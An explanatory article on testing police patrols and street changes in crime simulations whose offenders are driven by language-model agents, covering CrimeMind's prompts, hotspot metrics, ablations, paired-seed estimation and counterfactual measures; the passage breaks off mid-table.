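# Testing Patrols and Street Changes in Simulations with Language-Model Agents

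## What does it mean to test a policy on simulated people?

Policy simulation is the practice of trying a measure on a computer model of a population before trying it on a real one. A city that wants to know whether extra police patrols reduce street robbery cannot run the same month twice, once with the patrols and once without. If it adds patrols in June and compares June with May, any difference could also come from the weather, the school holidays or the arrest of two prolific robbers in late May. Birks, Groff and Malleson (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Criminology*, connect this difficulty with what the statistician Paul Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference": nobody can observe one subject under two different treatments at once. A simulation avoids this problem because researchers can run the same month, with the same streets and inhabitants, as often as they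 like and with any number of officers.

In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to decide what simulated people do. A simulated person controlled this way is called a *language-model agent*. The simulation program prompts the model with a description of the person and the situation, the model replies with a decision, and the program carries it out.

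### Two streets and three questions

Suppose a town has two shopping streets. Station Road had twelve robberies last month and has four patrol officers. Mill Lane had two robberies and has one officer. Someone who asks about "police and crime" in this town could be asking any of three questions.

Police may want to know where next month's robberies will happen. If most of last month's were on Station Road, they might predict that most of next month's will be there too. They don't need a theory of why people rob each other to make this prediction, and an accurate forecast helps whoever draws up the duty roster.

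They may want to know how crime differs between places with many police and places with few. Here, Station Road has four times as many officers as the other street and six times as many robberies. The officers are there because of the robberies, so the difference doesn't show that patrols cause robbery.

Or they may want to know what would happen on Station Road if the town sent two more officers there. A policy test has to answer this question, and neither the forecast nor the comparison does.

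The same problem arises in real cities, where crime often determines where officers are. *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention*, a study of Dallas, used records of the exact location of the city's patrol cars throughout 2009. It focused on absences that had a cause other than local crime, when a car left its own area to answer a call elsewhere. A 10% fall in police presence in the area left behind led to a 7% rise in crime. That estimate required an unusual database and a clever choice of moments, and it describes only Dallas in 2009.

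In a simulation the researcher decides where the officers go, so the police chief's reasons for sending them don't affect the comparison. An *intervention* is a change the researcher makes to one condition of the simulation while trying to hold the rest fixed, such as putting six officers on Station Road instead of four. A *counterfactual run* is a run of the same simulation with the intervention switched on or off, for comparison with the original run. The *treatment effect* is the difference in outcome between the runs, or groups, with and without the intervention. If simulated Station Road has twelve robberies with four officers and nine with six, the treatment effect is three fewer robberies. Chance affects the results of most simulations, so researchers run both versions many times and compare the averages.

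Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) describe the same logic for online forums in *From Plausible to Causal*. A community may adopt strict rules because its members are abusive, and then a comparison between communities will show strict rules and abuse together. A real discussion happens only once, but in a simulation the researcher can run the same discussion again without the moderator's warning. Because the researcher's plan determines who gets a warning, rather than anything in the discussion, the comparison is a true experiment, though only about the simulated forum.

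### Crime by written rules

This kind of experiment is older than language models. An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which many individual agents follow decision rules and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s. Agents from two groups are placed on a grid. At each step, an agent moves to an empty cell if too small a fraction of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours can sort the whole grid into separate blocks, although the rule doesn't specify that pattern.

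Criminologists took up the method because police records show where robberies happened, but not the hundreds of encounters that nearly became robberies. In an agent-based model of street crime, simulated offenders move along a street network, meet possible victims and apply a rule, such as a 40% chance of attacking whenever a lone victim is on the same block and no officer is. The researcher can log everything, including near misses, and can change the street network, the offenders or the patrols without changing the rest of the program.

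For street robbery, the rules have often come from *routine activity theory*, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979. On this theory, a crime needs three things in the same place at the same time: a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian can be a police officer, a shopkeeper or a passer-by. Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of people willing to commit it, because daily habits bring offenders and unguarded targets together more often. The theory also suggests that a city might add guardians by increasing patrols, or make a street look cared for, which may give an offender the impression that somebody is watching.

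No city could test the claim about daily habits directly, because it would have to get everyone out of the house more while keeping the numbers of potential offenders and victims constant. Elizabeth Groff held those numbers constant in a 2007 agent-based model and found that simulated people became more likely to be robbed as they spent more time away from home. Birks and colleagues count this as support for the theory. It shows that the mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, but some other mechanism might produce it too. Modellers call this *equifinality*, and it means that a simulation can reproduce a city's crime map for the wrong reasons.

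Researchers soon moved from testing theories to testing policies. Field trials had found that patrols in *hotspots*, the small areas that account for a large share of crime, reduce crime there, but had not shown whether using them throughout a city would reduce crime overall. In 2017, David Weisburd and colleagues simulated street robbery in the same city under four conditions: no police, random patrols, and hotspot patrols at low and at high intensity. The hotspot patrols significantly reduced robbery across the simulated city. Nick Malleson and colleagues simulated the effect of an urban regeneration scheme on burglary, using a model in which burglars build up a mental map as they move about. A small number of houses ended up at higher risk because the new layout changed which houses the burglars came to know. The researchers recommended giving those houses better locks and other protection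 first.

How far a police chief should trust such results depends largely on the rules written for the simulated offenders. Birks and colleagues report the familiar objection that models are simply collections of assumptions, and they accept it. If the rule has offenders hold back whenever an officer is on the block, then adding officers will reduce robbery on those blocks. The simulation adds what nobody can work out in their head, such as whether the offenders who hold back here will find a victim two streets away. Theory seldom specifies the rule precisely enough. Routine activity theory holds that a capable guardian prevents crime, but it doesn't specify whether an officer eighty metres away and facing the other way counts as one, so the programmer has to choose a cutoff distance.

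### A language model in place of the rule

Social scientists outside the field long complained about this. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) recounts their criticism that the agents were supposed to be intelligent, adapt and remember, but the programs contained a series of "if-then" statements that often reflected whatever had seemed sensible to the modeller. From about 2010, interest shifted to analysing large sets of digital data. In 2023, researchers used language models to play the inhabitants of a small artificial town resembling The Sims, and the inhabitants behaved in recognisably human ways. Many more such simulations followed.

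Each agent typically has a persona (age, occupation, habits, sometimes taken from real survey or census data), a memory from which the program retrieves relevant past events, and often a planning step. When the agent has to make a decision, the program combines these with a description of the surroundings in a prompt. The designer doesn't have to specify the distance beyond which a police officer no longer affects the decision, because the model bases its answer on the large amount of text about people, streets and police it was trained on. In *CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a street-crime simulation based on routine activity theory, the answer is a yes-or-no decision on whether to commit the crime, with a justification in ordinary language.

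Using a language model gives the modeller more flexibility but much less control. Anyone can read a written rule, and a rule-based simulation started from the same random seed will repeat itself exactly. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when the wording changes, or misinterpret the situation. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effects of using a language model in the simplest setting its authors could find, Schelling's grid. They changed only one agent. The ordinary agents counted similar neighbours by comparing a label, but this agent sent descriptions of its neighbours to a language model, which had to call one of two functions to count each neighbour as similar or different. Larger models did this successfully, but some smaller ones misclassified simple cases, called the wrong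 function or became unusable over repeated calls. With a language model in place, the share of contented agents changed over time as it had in the original, but the simulation ran far more slowly.

This is only slightly reassuring. The grid has 400 cells and about 80% of them are occupied, so only one agent in roughly 320 was using a language model, and even a badly confused one could hardly have changed the average. More importantly, the old rule supplied the correct answer to that agent's task. When a simulated offender decides whether to rob a stranger on Station Road, the researcher has no correct answer to compare the decision with, even if the offender walks away from an easy victim.

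Larooij and Törnberg think that language models may make the old problems of validation worse, for three reasons. First, nobody can trace why a model with billions of parameters gave one answer rather than another. Second, models asked to play a member of a social group tend to exaggerate stereotypes, and they may also repeat history from their training data instead of working out what would happen next. Third, models make things up, so an agent may "recall" an event that never took place in the simulation. Repeating history is a particular problem for policy tests. A model trained on many articles about the success of hotspot patrols could produce offenders who stay at home when patrols increase, and the simulation would then reproduce the articles' conclusions instead of testing the policy. Still, language models should be compared with the hand-written rules used before them, which were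 also guesses. The main advantage of those rules was that a critic could find the relevant line and object to it.

### Where people use them

Policies outside crime are also tested on simulated people. Online platforms normally try out a new recommendation rule by A/B testing, applying it to some users and comparing them with the rest, so any harm reaches real people before anyone has measured it. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests policies on simulated users, agents who post, reply, and follow or unfollow one another as people do on X and Weibo. Huang, Cao and colleagues trained the underlying model on records of what real users had done, rather than relying on prompts alone. In one experiment, a fifth of the simulated users began by posting a piece of misinformation. An automatic policy that adjusted whose posts others could see reduced the misinformation ratio,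 a measure of how far such content spreads, from 40% to 24%. In another experiment, a policy for recommending posts raised the proportion of interactions between simulated users with opposing views from 4% to 56%, and the exchanges became somewhat less toxic.

Those effects are large, but there are two reasons to be careful with them. The policies learned by trial and error on simulated users and were then scored on the same kind of simulated users, so a policy could do well by exploiting a quirk of the agents that real people do not share. The main experiments also compare the agents with real users only in what they write and do. The trained agents matched the real user's type of action about 66% of the time, but none of these experiments compares a policy's effect in the sandbox with its effect on a real platform.

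Emergency planners have also tried the method. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation in which 500 agents play students at a university graduation ceremony. The agents hear an evacuation announcement, exchange messages with those nearby and choose an exit.

### Two doubts

All these uses raise the question of whether the simulated effect matches the real one. If a simulation produces three fewer robberies on Station Road, Goyal and colleagues would call that result a *simulator-conditional estimate*, meaning a treatment effect that holds inside the simulation but is not yet evidence about the real world. The estimate may be too large, too small, or have the wrong sign, and running the simulation another thousand times will make it more precise without correcting the error.

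The other doubt is whether the agents' explanations give the real causes of their decisions. Unlike a rule-based agent, a language-model agent can give a reason for what it did, and designers treat this as an advantage. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which policymakers intervene in a running simulation, compare the resulting branches, and inspect the agents' reasons to understand the crowd's behaviour. Suppose that a simulated offender on Station Road holds back and gives as the reason that an officer was standing at the corner. A police chief would naturally conclude that officers should stand at corners, where people can see them. But the model might have produced the same decision with the corner empty, because of something else in the prompt, such as the area's average income. The advice drawn from the explanation could then be wrong even if the robbery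 count was accurate.

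## How does a simulated offender decide?

In CrimeMind, a language model makes the final decision about each crime, and ordinary code does everything before that. The code puts an offender in the city, moves them around, counts the police nearby and looks up facts about the neighbourhood. It then copies all of this into the prompt. An extra patrol or a cleaner street can affect crime only through one of these steps.

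### The city and its people

Zeng and colleagues simulated Chicago, New York, Dallas and Los Angeles, dividing each city into census block groups. These are small areas, usually with between 600 and 3,000 inhabitants, for which the US Census Bureau publishes population and income figures. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, gave Google Street View photographs a *perceived safety score* for how safe the place looks, and the program averaged the scores within each area. A larger language model then wrote a summary of the area, with phrases such as "dim lighting" or "visible neglect". If Station Road and a quiet lane behind it fall in the same block group, they share one score and one summary.

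The simulated population consists of 4,000 residents, 1,000 potential offenders and 500 police officers. Offenders make up a fifth of the civilians, a share for which Zeng and colleagues cite FBI testimony to a US Senate committee in 1996. Only the potential offenders decide whether to commit crimes. A resident can't turn to robbery after losing a job, so the simulation can't be used to test schemes that keep people from turning to crime. A run takes about three hours and has 50 time steps. At each step, the program sends the language model at least one prompt per offender, for a total of at least 50,000 prompts.

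The agents move by a fixed rule that involves no language model. Song, Koren and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility*, worked it out from mobile phone data, including a year of records from three million users. They found that people try new places less and less often and keep going back to a few familiar ones. In their rule, the chance that a person's next move leads somewhere new is

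P(new place) = ρ × S^(−γ)

where S is the number of different places the person has visited so far. In the phone data, γ was about 0.21 and ρ averaged about 0.6. With these values, someone who has visited ten places has a 37% chance of trying a new one next, and someone who has visited a hundred has a 23% chance. Otherwise the person returns to a known place, and the more often they have been there, the more likely they are to pick it. When they do go somewhere new, the rule draws the direction at random.

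This movement rule doesn't take into account police or how a street looks, so a simulated offender can't avoid Station Road because of its new patrol or seek out a badly lit street. Offenders arrive out of habit or by chance, and only then does the language model decide whether they rob somebody. This matters for *displacement*, which is crime moving to nearby places when something deters it in one place. An offender who holds back on Station Road may still rob somebody elsewhere at a later step, but will never go there to avoid the police. Zeng and colleagues list the movement rule as a limitation and plan to replace it with something more responsive.

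The movement rule also weakens one of Zeng and colleagues' arguments for the simulation's realism. Real offenders tend to commit crimes near home, and CrimeMind's offenders stayed closer to home than those in the rule-based models used for comparison. This counts in CrimeMind's favour, but a rule that keeps sending people back to familiar places would tend to keep their crimes near home whatever the language model replied.

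### What goes into the prompt

The program fills in the same template for every offender. Its three middle parts follow routine activity theory.

| Part of the prompt | What the program fills in |
|---|---|
| Context | City, mayor, political party, the city's overall strategy |
| Motivation | The offender's ID, gender, race, home, past movements, criminal record and current location |
| Target | The possible victims |
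| Guardianship | Number of officers on patrol, written description of the area, safety score from 0 to 1, number of shops and other points of interest, population, average income, poverty ratio, housing value |
| Synthesis | City, mayor, party and strategy again |

Each part includes questions for the model to answer. One question under motivation is whether the criminal record indicates desperation or opportunism. Some questions have no obvious answer. For example, the model has to decide whether a large population gives an offender anonymity or means more people are watching. In the synthesis, it weighs the three parts and predicts whether the offender will act. Its reply contains the prediction, the victim's ID if there is one, and the reasoning.

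The prompt gives patrol density, the number of police officers in an area during a period, as a single number under guardianship. Beside it are two questions: whether the number is high or low for the area, and how visible and active the officers are likely to be. The prompt has no information about the officers' visibility or activity, so the model has to guess. The prompt also includes the area's population, but this comes from the census while the number of officers comes from the simulation. The two are on different scales, which makes it hard to judge whether the number of officers is high for the population.

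The modeller's old problem of choosing a cutoff distance also remains, because the boundary of the block group now serves as the cutoff. An officer half a mile away in the same block group counts in full, while one standing just across the boundary doesn't count.

A change in policing could also enter the prompt through the field for the city's strategy. This would be much less targeted than adding officers to Station Road, because a sentence about a police crackdown would appear in the prompt of every offender in the city, including those in areas with no officers.

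The prompt represents street appearance with a written description and a safety score. It defines a score of zero as very unsafe, without guardianship and suitable for crime, and a score of one as the opposite. Zeng and colleagues also tell the model that a low score "may encourage crime motivation". So if raising the score reduces crime in the simulation, the result partly reflects their own instruction. In this respect the prompt resembles the rules it replaced, except that a rule would also have fixed the size of the effect.

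The template has no field for the offender's age or the time of day, both of which might matter to a robber. A street that feels safe at noon may be deserted at midnight. The template does include the real names of the city and its mayor, so a good match with Chicago's crime map might partly reflect news reports in the model's training data.

### A criminologist's prediction

The instructions tell the language model to act as an expert criminologist who predicts what an offender will do, rather than as the offender. They describe the offender as "very likely to commit a crime" before giving the model any details. Zeng and colleagues chose this framing to keep the model from directly imitating unethical behaviour and to limit the effect of biases in its training data, though they concede that it does so imperfectly.

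This makes the decision a forecast by someone well read in criminology. The prompt includes a question about how the offender's profile fits common theories of motivation, and lists three as examples. A real robber may be drunk or desperate, or may not notice the officer on the corner. An expert who reasons from the textbook will expect police to deter crime, which adds to the risk that simulated offenders respond to patrols more reliably than real ones would.

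It is unclear how much the framing matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of prompting a model to represent people of a given race and gender. Telling the model to be the person produced much the same results as describing the person from outside. An interview format, in which the person's characteristics came up as answers to questions, produced less stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of real people. So switching from "you are an offender" to "predict this offender" may change less than one would expect. But the researchers did not ask their models about crime or cast them as experts.

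In their tests, the models' self-descriptions were more stereotyped when a prompt stated race and gender outright, as in "a Hispanic woman", than when it implied them through a title and surname. With a labelled field like CrimeMind's, the gaps between groups were somewhere in between. A model that links race with crime could predict more robberies by Black offenders than by white offenders with the same record, and would then put more crime in the areas where Black offenders live. The comparison with police data wouldn't necessarily expose this. If officers watch those areas more closely and record more of what happens there, the bias could even improve the match. Zeng and colleagues mention inherited bias as a limitation, but none of their reported tests removes the offender's race.

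*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates offenders' decisions without simulating a city. It gave 10,000 agents profiles that included age, income, religion and drug use, put each agent in a single scene, and offered two legal options and one illegal one. In one scene, the illegal option was to attack somebody with a bottle in a bar. When the agents ran on the language model Qwen2.5-72B, 0.25% chose to attack, close to the official assault rate of 0.26% in a developed country that the paper calls Country A. When they ran on LLaMA3.3-70B, 12% did. The profiles and the scene were the same, so the choice of model alone changed the simulated rate almost fiftyfold.

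Even the close match is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The simulated figure is the share of people who attack once they are in that bar, while the official figure is the number of assaults per inhabitant, including the many inhabitants who were never in such a situation.

Wang and colleagues also varied what the agents believed about punishment, on a scale from 0 to 5. When the agents were told that people rarely get into trouble, crime rose sharply. At level 3, where serious consequences were likely, no agent in Country A chose to steal, attack or take part in the sex trade, which is illegal in most of that country. Real people commit all three despite the threat of serious punishment. A short statement about risk can evidently have a large effect on a language model's decisions, and both the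 number of officers and the safety score in CrimeMind are statements of this kind.

### How well does the crime map match?

Zeng and colleagues compared the simulated crimes in each block group with city crime records. Their main measure is the *hotspot hit rate* (HR), the share of real hotspots that appear on the simulation's list of the highest-crime areas. For HR@1.0, the simulation's list is as long as the list of real hotspots, and for HR@2.0 it is twice as long. They also used the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ.

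Suppose a town has six areas and had twenty robberies last month. Areas A and B are its hotspots, and two simulations are each meant to reproduce the pattern.

| Area | Real robberies | Simulation X | Simulation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two worst areas in Simulation X are A and C. Only A is a real hotspot, so HR@1.0 is 0.5. The four worst areas in X also include B, so its HR@2.0 is 1. The two worst areas in Simulation Y are A and B, so its HR@1.0 is 1.

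To calculate the divergence, first turn the counts into shares of the total. Call an area's real share p, its simulated share q and the average of the two m. Then add up over all the areas:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In Simulation X, only B and C are wrong. Their real shares are 0.3 and 0.1, their simulated shares are 0.1 and 0.3, and the average is 0.2 for both. The divergence is about 0.075. For Simulation Y, it is about 0.26, because Y puts nine-tenths of the robberies in one area. Y is therefore better at finding hotspots but much worse at reproducing the overall pattern.

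Neither measure depends on the total amount of crime. If robberies in Simulation X doubled in every area, raising the total from twenty to forty, its scores would stay the same. This makes the measures less useful for policy, because a treatment effect on robbery is usually a change in the number of robberies.

The table below compares CrimeMind's results in the four cities with those of three rule-based models and a deep-learning model that estimates crime from street photographs. The random baseline makes decisions by chance.

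| City | HR@2.0, random | HR@2.0, best rival | HR@2.0, CrimeMind | Divergence, best rival | Divergence, CrimeMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.480 | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Dallas | 0.431 | 0.590 | 0.638 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Los Angeles | 0.431 | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.077 | 0.102 |
| New York | 0.426 | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.289 | 0.175 |

CrimeMind has the best hit rate in every city, and its lead is larger on the stricter HR@1.0, where it scores 0.522 in Chicago and the best rival scores 0.422. When the list of predicted hotspots is twice as long as it needs to be, random guessing finds 48% of Chicago's hotspots and CrimeMind finds 72%, a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. In New York, it achieves about a sixth of the possible improvement.

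CrimeMind is better than the baselines at finding hotspots and sometimes better at reproducing the whole map. Zeng and colleagues claim more in their discussion of Chicago, where they say it beats all the baselines on all the measures and has the lowest divergence. But in their own table, the rule-based hotspot model has a lower divergence in Chicago, and two rule-based models do in Los Angeles. In every city except Chicago, at least one baseline also beats CrimeMind on another measure, the typical size of the error in each area.

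The comparison models may not be the strongest available. For the hotspot model, Zeng and colleagues cite the 2017 patrol simulation in *Can Hot Spots Policing Reduce Crime in Urban Areas?* by Weisburd, Braga and colleagues, who weren't trying to forecast a particular city's crime map. In Los Angeles, the rule-based burglary model found fewer hotspots than the random baseline did, so beating it doesn't prove much about written rules.

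### Taking inputs away

To see which parts of the design mattered, Zeng and colleagues reran the Chicago simulation with some of them removed, a test called an *ablation*. When they removed the module that structures the decision around routine activity theory, HR@2.0 fell from 0.7157 to 0.6222 and HR@1.0 fell from 0.522 to 0.364. That HR@1.0 is worse than all three rule-based models', so the language model evidently needed the theory to outperform them. The divergence, however, improved slightly, from 0.084 to 0.075.

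Removing the safety score had almost the reverse effect. HR@2.0 fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.696, but the divergence nearly doubled, to 0.160. Removing only the written descriptions or only the census figures did less harm. Oddly, when Zeng and colleagues removed the score, the descriptions and the census figures together, the divergence was 0.130, lower than when they removed the score alone. They also state that this stripped-down version still outperforms the traditional models on HR@2.0, but its score of 0.650 is below the burglary model's 0.661. They report a single result for each condition, with no range over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

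In the safety-score ablation, Zeng and colleagues deleted the score for every area in Chicago and checked how well the resulting map matched the records. The result can't support the conclusion that improving the look of a street reduces crime in the simulation. Testing that would require keeping the score in every prompt, raising it in one area, say from 0.3 to 0.7, and counting the crimes there and nearby.

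The two tests can easily give different results. Suppose the model reacts only to scores below 0.2. Deleting the score would make the map less accurate, because the worst areas would no longer stand out, but raising a street's score from 0.3 to 0.7 would change nothing. Or suppose that shabby areas are nearly always poor. Without the score, the model could use the poverty ratio to produce much the same map. But with both in the prompt, a higher score might still lead it to predict fewer crimes.

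Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have encountered the same problem. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that an ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and according to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the measured importance of an input may then reflect the model's behaviour on nonsense. The danger is probably smaller here, because a prompt with one line missing is still readable English. It would be greater if the rest of the prompt still referred to a score that had been removed.

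Even a clean change in the score may not show that the altered feature affects crime. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's prediction changes when a researcher alters one feature. They describe the difference as "inherently association", and it identifies a direct cause of the outcome only under certain conditions, which unobserved features can violate. A language model trained on many accounts of crime in run-down streets will probably predict less crime in a tidy one, whether or not tidying streets prevents it.

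Zeng and colleagues say that CrimeMind users could change how streets look, but they report no experiment that changes only this. One of their two counterfactual experiments adds the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests to the prompts in Chicago, and the other changes policing in Dallas.

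## How is a policy's effect calculated from simulated runs?

In their Dallas experiment, Zeng and colleagues compared random patrols with a version of the crime plan the city's mayor introduced in 2020. The simulated city had 7,926 crimes without the plan and 5,218 with it, a fall of 34%. But the totals would differ by chance even between two runs with identical policing. Zeng and colleagues give one total for each condition and no measure of this variation, so readers can't rule out chance as the explanation, though the fall may well be too large for that.

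### From two runs to an estimate

The researcher first fixes everything the policy isn't supposed to change: the residents and offenders, their homes and criminal records, the data about each street, the wording of the prompt and the version of the language model. Before seeing any results, they also choose the outcome to measure, such as the number of robberies on Station Road in a month. Then they simulate the month twice, once with four officers there and once with six. Both runs start from the same *random seed*, a number from which the program generates its random choices. The researcher repeats the pair of runs with new seeds and averages the differences in outcome between the runs in each pair.

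Here are five invented pairs.

| Seed | Robberies, four officers | Robberies, six officers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 17 | 13 | −4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | −3 |

Seed 3 produces a busy month in both runs and seed 4 a quiet one, so most of the variation disappears when the researcher subtracts one run's count from the other's. The 95% confidence interval, a range indicating how far chance could have moved the average, is 1.8 to 4.2 fewer robberies. If the same ten counts had come from ten different seeds, the average would still be three fewer, but the interval would be about eight fewer to two more, so the researcher couldn't rule out that patrols increase robbery.

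Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the general formula. For M pairs, with outcome A without the intervention and B with it,

variance of the estimate = (1/M) × [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. In the table, the variances are 13.5 and 8.5 and the covariance is 10.5, so the expression in brackets equals 1. With unrelated seeds, the covariance would be zero and the expression would equal 22.

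Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that pairing made the estimate more precise in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government could add a basic income to its tax policy. Over 44 runs, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039, with a paired interval of 0.027 to 0.052. When Sharma treated the same runs as unrelated, the interval included zero. Pairing brings no benefit if the two outcomes are unrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if one tends to rise when the other falls.

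### When the paired runs drift apart

The seed selects a fixed list of random numbers, and many simulation programs use them in order. Suppose the program takes a number after each robbery to decide how much money the robber got. With four officers on Station Road, an offender robs somebody there, and the program uses the 5,001st number to set the amount. With six officers there, he doesn't rob anyone, so the 5,001st number goes to the next decision, perhaps which way another offender turns across town. From then on, matching decisions in the two runs get different numbers. People end up in different places even though no chain of events connects them to the patrol.

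Buffalo and colleagues point out that even a vaccine with no effect could change a simulated epidemic this way, because the program takes an extra random number for each vaccinated person. Averages over many seeds remain correct, but the noise no longer cancels within a pair of runs. They solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "offender 217, step 12, direction". The modeller then has to decide which events are the same in both runs. If offender 217 meets a student outside the station in one run and a nurse in the other, it could be the same encounter with a different victim or a new encounter.

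Runs with matched random numbers still diverge eventually, because the policy itself changes what happens. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues tested the method on a simulated HIV prevention programme. Reusing the seed alone took 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision over five years, but only 1.4 times as many over fifty years, by which time the programme had affected most of the simulated population. Matching should therefore help more when testing two extra officers on one street than when testing a reorganisation of the whole police force.

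A language model adds randomness that the simulation's seed usually doesn't control. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran pairs of simulated markets in which the seed fixed the traders' starting cash, shares and order of play. Nothing fixed the models' replies in their first experiments, so they warn against treating those pairs as exact counterfactuals.

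Rerunning a simulation with the same seeds and prompts can change its conclusion. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language-model agents run four companies in a supply chain, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant, and measured how much more their orders fluctuated than customer demand. When Amar repeated the games with the same seeds and prompts, the supplier's figure for one seed went from 8 to 134. In the rerun, the fire made the factory's orders fluctuate about six times as much. The original games had shown almost no effect, but in some of those without a fire, calls to the model had failed and the program had recorded each failed call as an order of zero. A crime simulation that recorded failed calls as "no crime" would make its offenders look more law-abiding, and it would distort the treatment effect if calls failed more often in one condition.

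Researchers can also reuse the randomness in the model's word choices. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. If the software saves those numbers, it can reuse them after the prompt changes. It then picks a different word only if that word has become more likely relative to the original one. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) used this method on an agent that configures a mobile network. Their predictions of how a different instruction would have changed data speeds had about half the error of a fresh run. The method needs access to the software that picks the words, so it works best with models that researchers run themselves.

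Otherwise the researcher needs more runs. The studies in *SocioVerse2* (2026) mostly use three to ten per condition, including five for a simulation of segregation in Chicago. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and reports thirty. At about three hours per run, thirty pairs of CrimeMind runs would take 180 hours if run one after another, and halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

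Li and Bandyopadhyay count each seed as one observation, however many decisions its run contains. One CrimeMind run contains about 50,000 decisions, but they all belong to one simulated city with one history, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

### One decision, one street, one town

An extra patrol could change a single offender's decision, the number of robberies on Station Road, or the number in the whole town. To measure its effect on a decision, a researcher can freeze one moment of the simulation and prompt the model many times about the same offender, sometimes with four officers in the prompt and sometimes with six. Measuring the other two effects requires complete runs.

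Suppose one of the extra officers on Station Road used to patrol Mill Lane, and many paired runs produce these average counts.

| Area | Without the change | With the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station Road | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Mill Lane | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Rest of town | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Whole town | 20 | 19 | −1 |

Robberies on Mill Lane rise because the street has lost its only officer and because some of the offenders who held back on Station Road rob somebody there later. Field experiments have measured how often crime moves like this in reality. In the simulation, a researcher who used Mill Lane as an untreated comparison would add its rise to Station Road's fall and credit the patrols with preventing five robberies, when the whole town had only one fewer. Comparing two complete runs avoids this mistake, because the run without the change shows how many robberies Mill Lane would have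 had if its officer had stayed.

Areas also affect one another through offenders' histories. Because the prompt includes the offender's criminal record, a robbery that doesn't happen on Station Road can change the model's later decisions about that offender anywhere in the city.

In the Dallas experiment, crime fell by 49% in the hotspots, from 4,113 to 2,101, and by 34% across the whole city. Subtracting the hotspot figures from the city totals gives a fall of only 18% elsewhere, so a report that gives one of these percentages has to specify the area. None of them is the effect of patrols alone, because Zeng and colleagues also had the ten most active offenders arrested at every step.

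Interaction between agents can also magnify or shrink an effect on individual decisions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers changed only how the prompt presented the player's persona. Against opponents that followed fixed strategies, this changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, cooperation fell from 98% to 23%, because each agent's choices affected the other's in later rounds. With a DeepSeek model, interaction made the effect smaller. So if six officers make one offender slightly less likely to act, the effect on the town could be large, negligible or in the opposite direction.

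### Would the robbery have happened anyway?

An average doesn't directly show whether more officers would have prevented a particular robbery on Station Road. Goyal and colleagues propose two measures for questions of this kind. Climate scientists have used these measures to study whether a cause such as global warming was responsible for a particular weather event.

In an invented example, the outcome is whether Station Road has a robbery on a given evening. X = 1 means there is no extra patrol, and X = 0 means there is one. Over many runs, the probability of a robbery is p1 = 0.20 without the extra patrol and p0 = 0.12 with it.

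The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to evenings with a robbery and no extra patrol. It is the probability that the robbery would not have happened if the patrol had been there:

PN = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 0.12/0.20 = 0.40

The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to evenings with the extra patrol and no robbery. It is the probability that there would have been a robbery without the patrol:

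PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1 − 0.80/0.88 ≈ 0.09

Both formulas are easier to follow with a hundred evenings.

| Evenings | Without extra patrol | With extra patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Robbery | Robbery |
| 8 | Robbery | No robbery |
| 80 | No robbery | No robbery |

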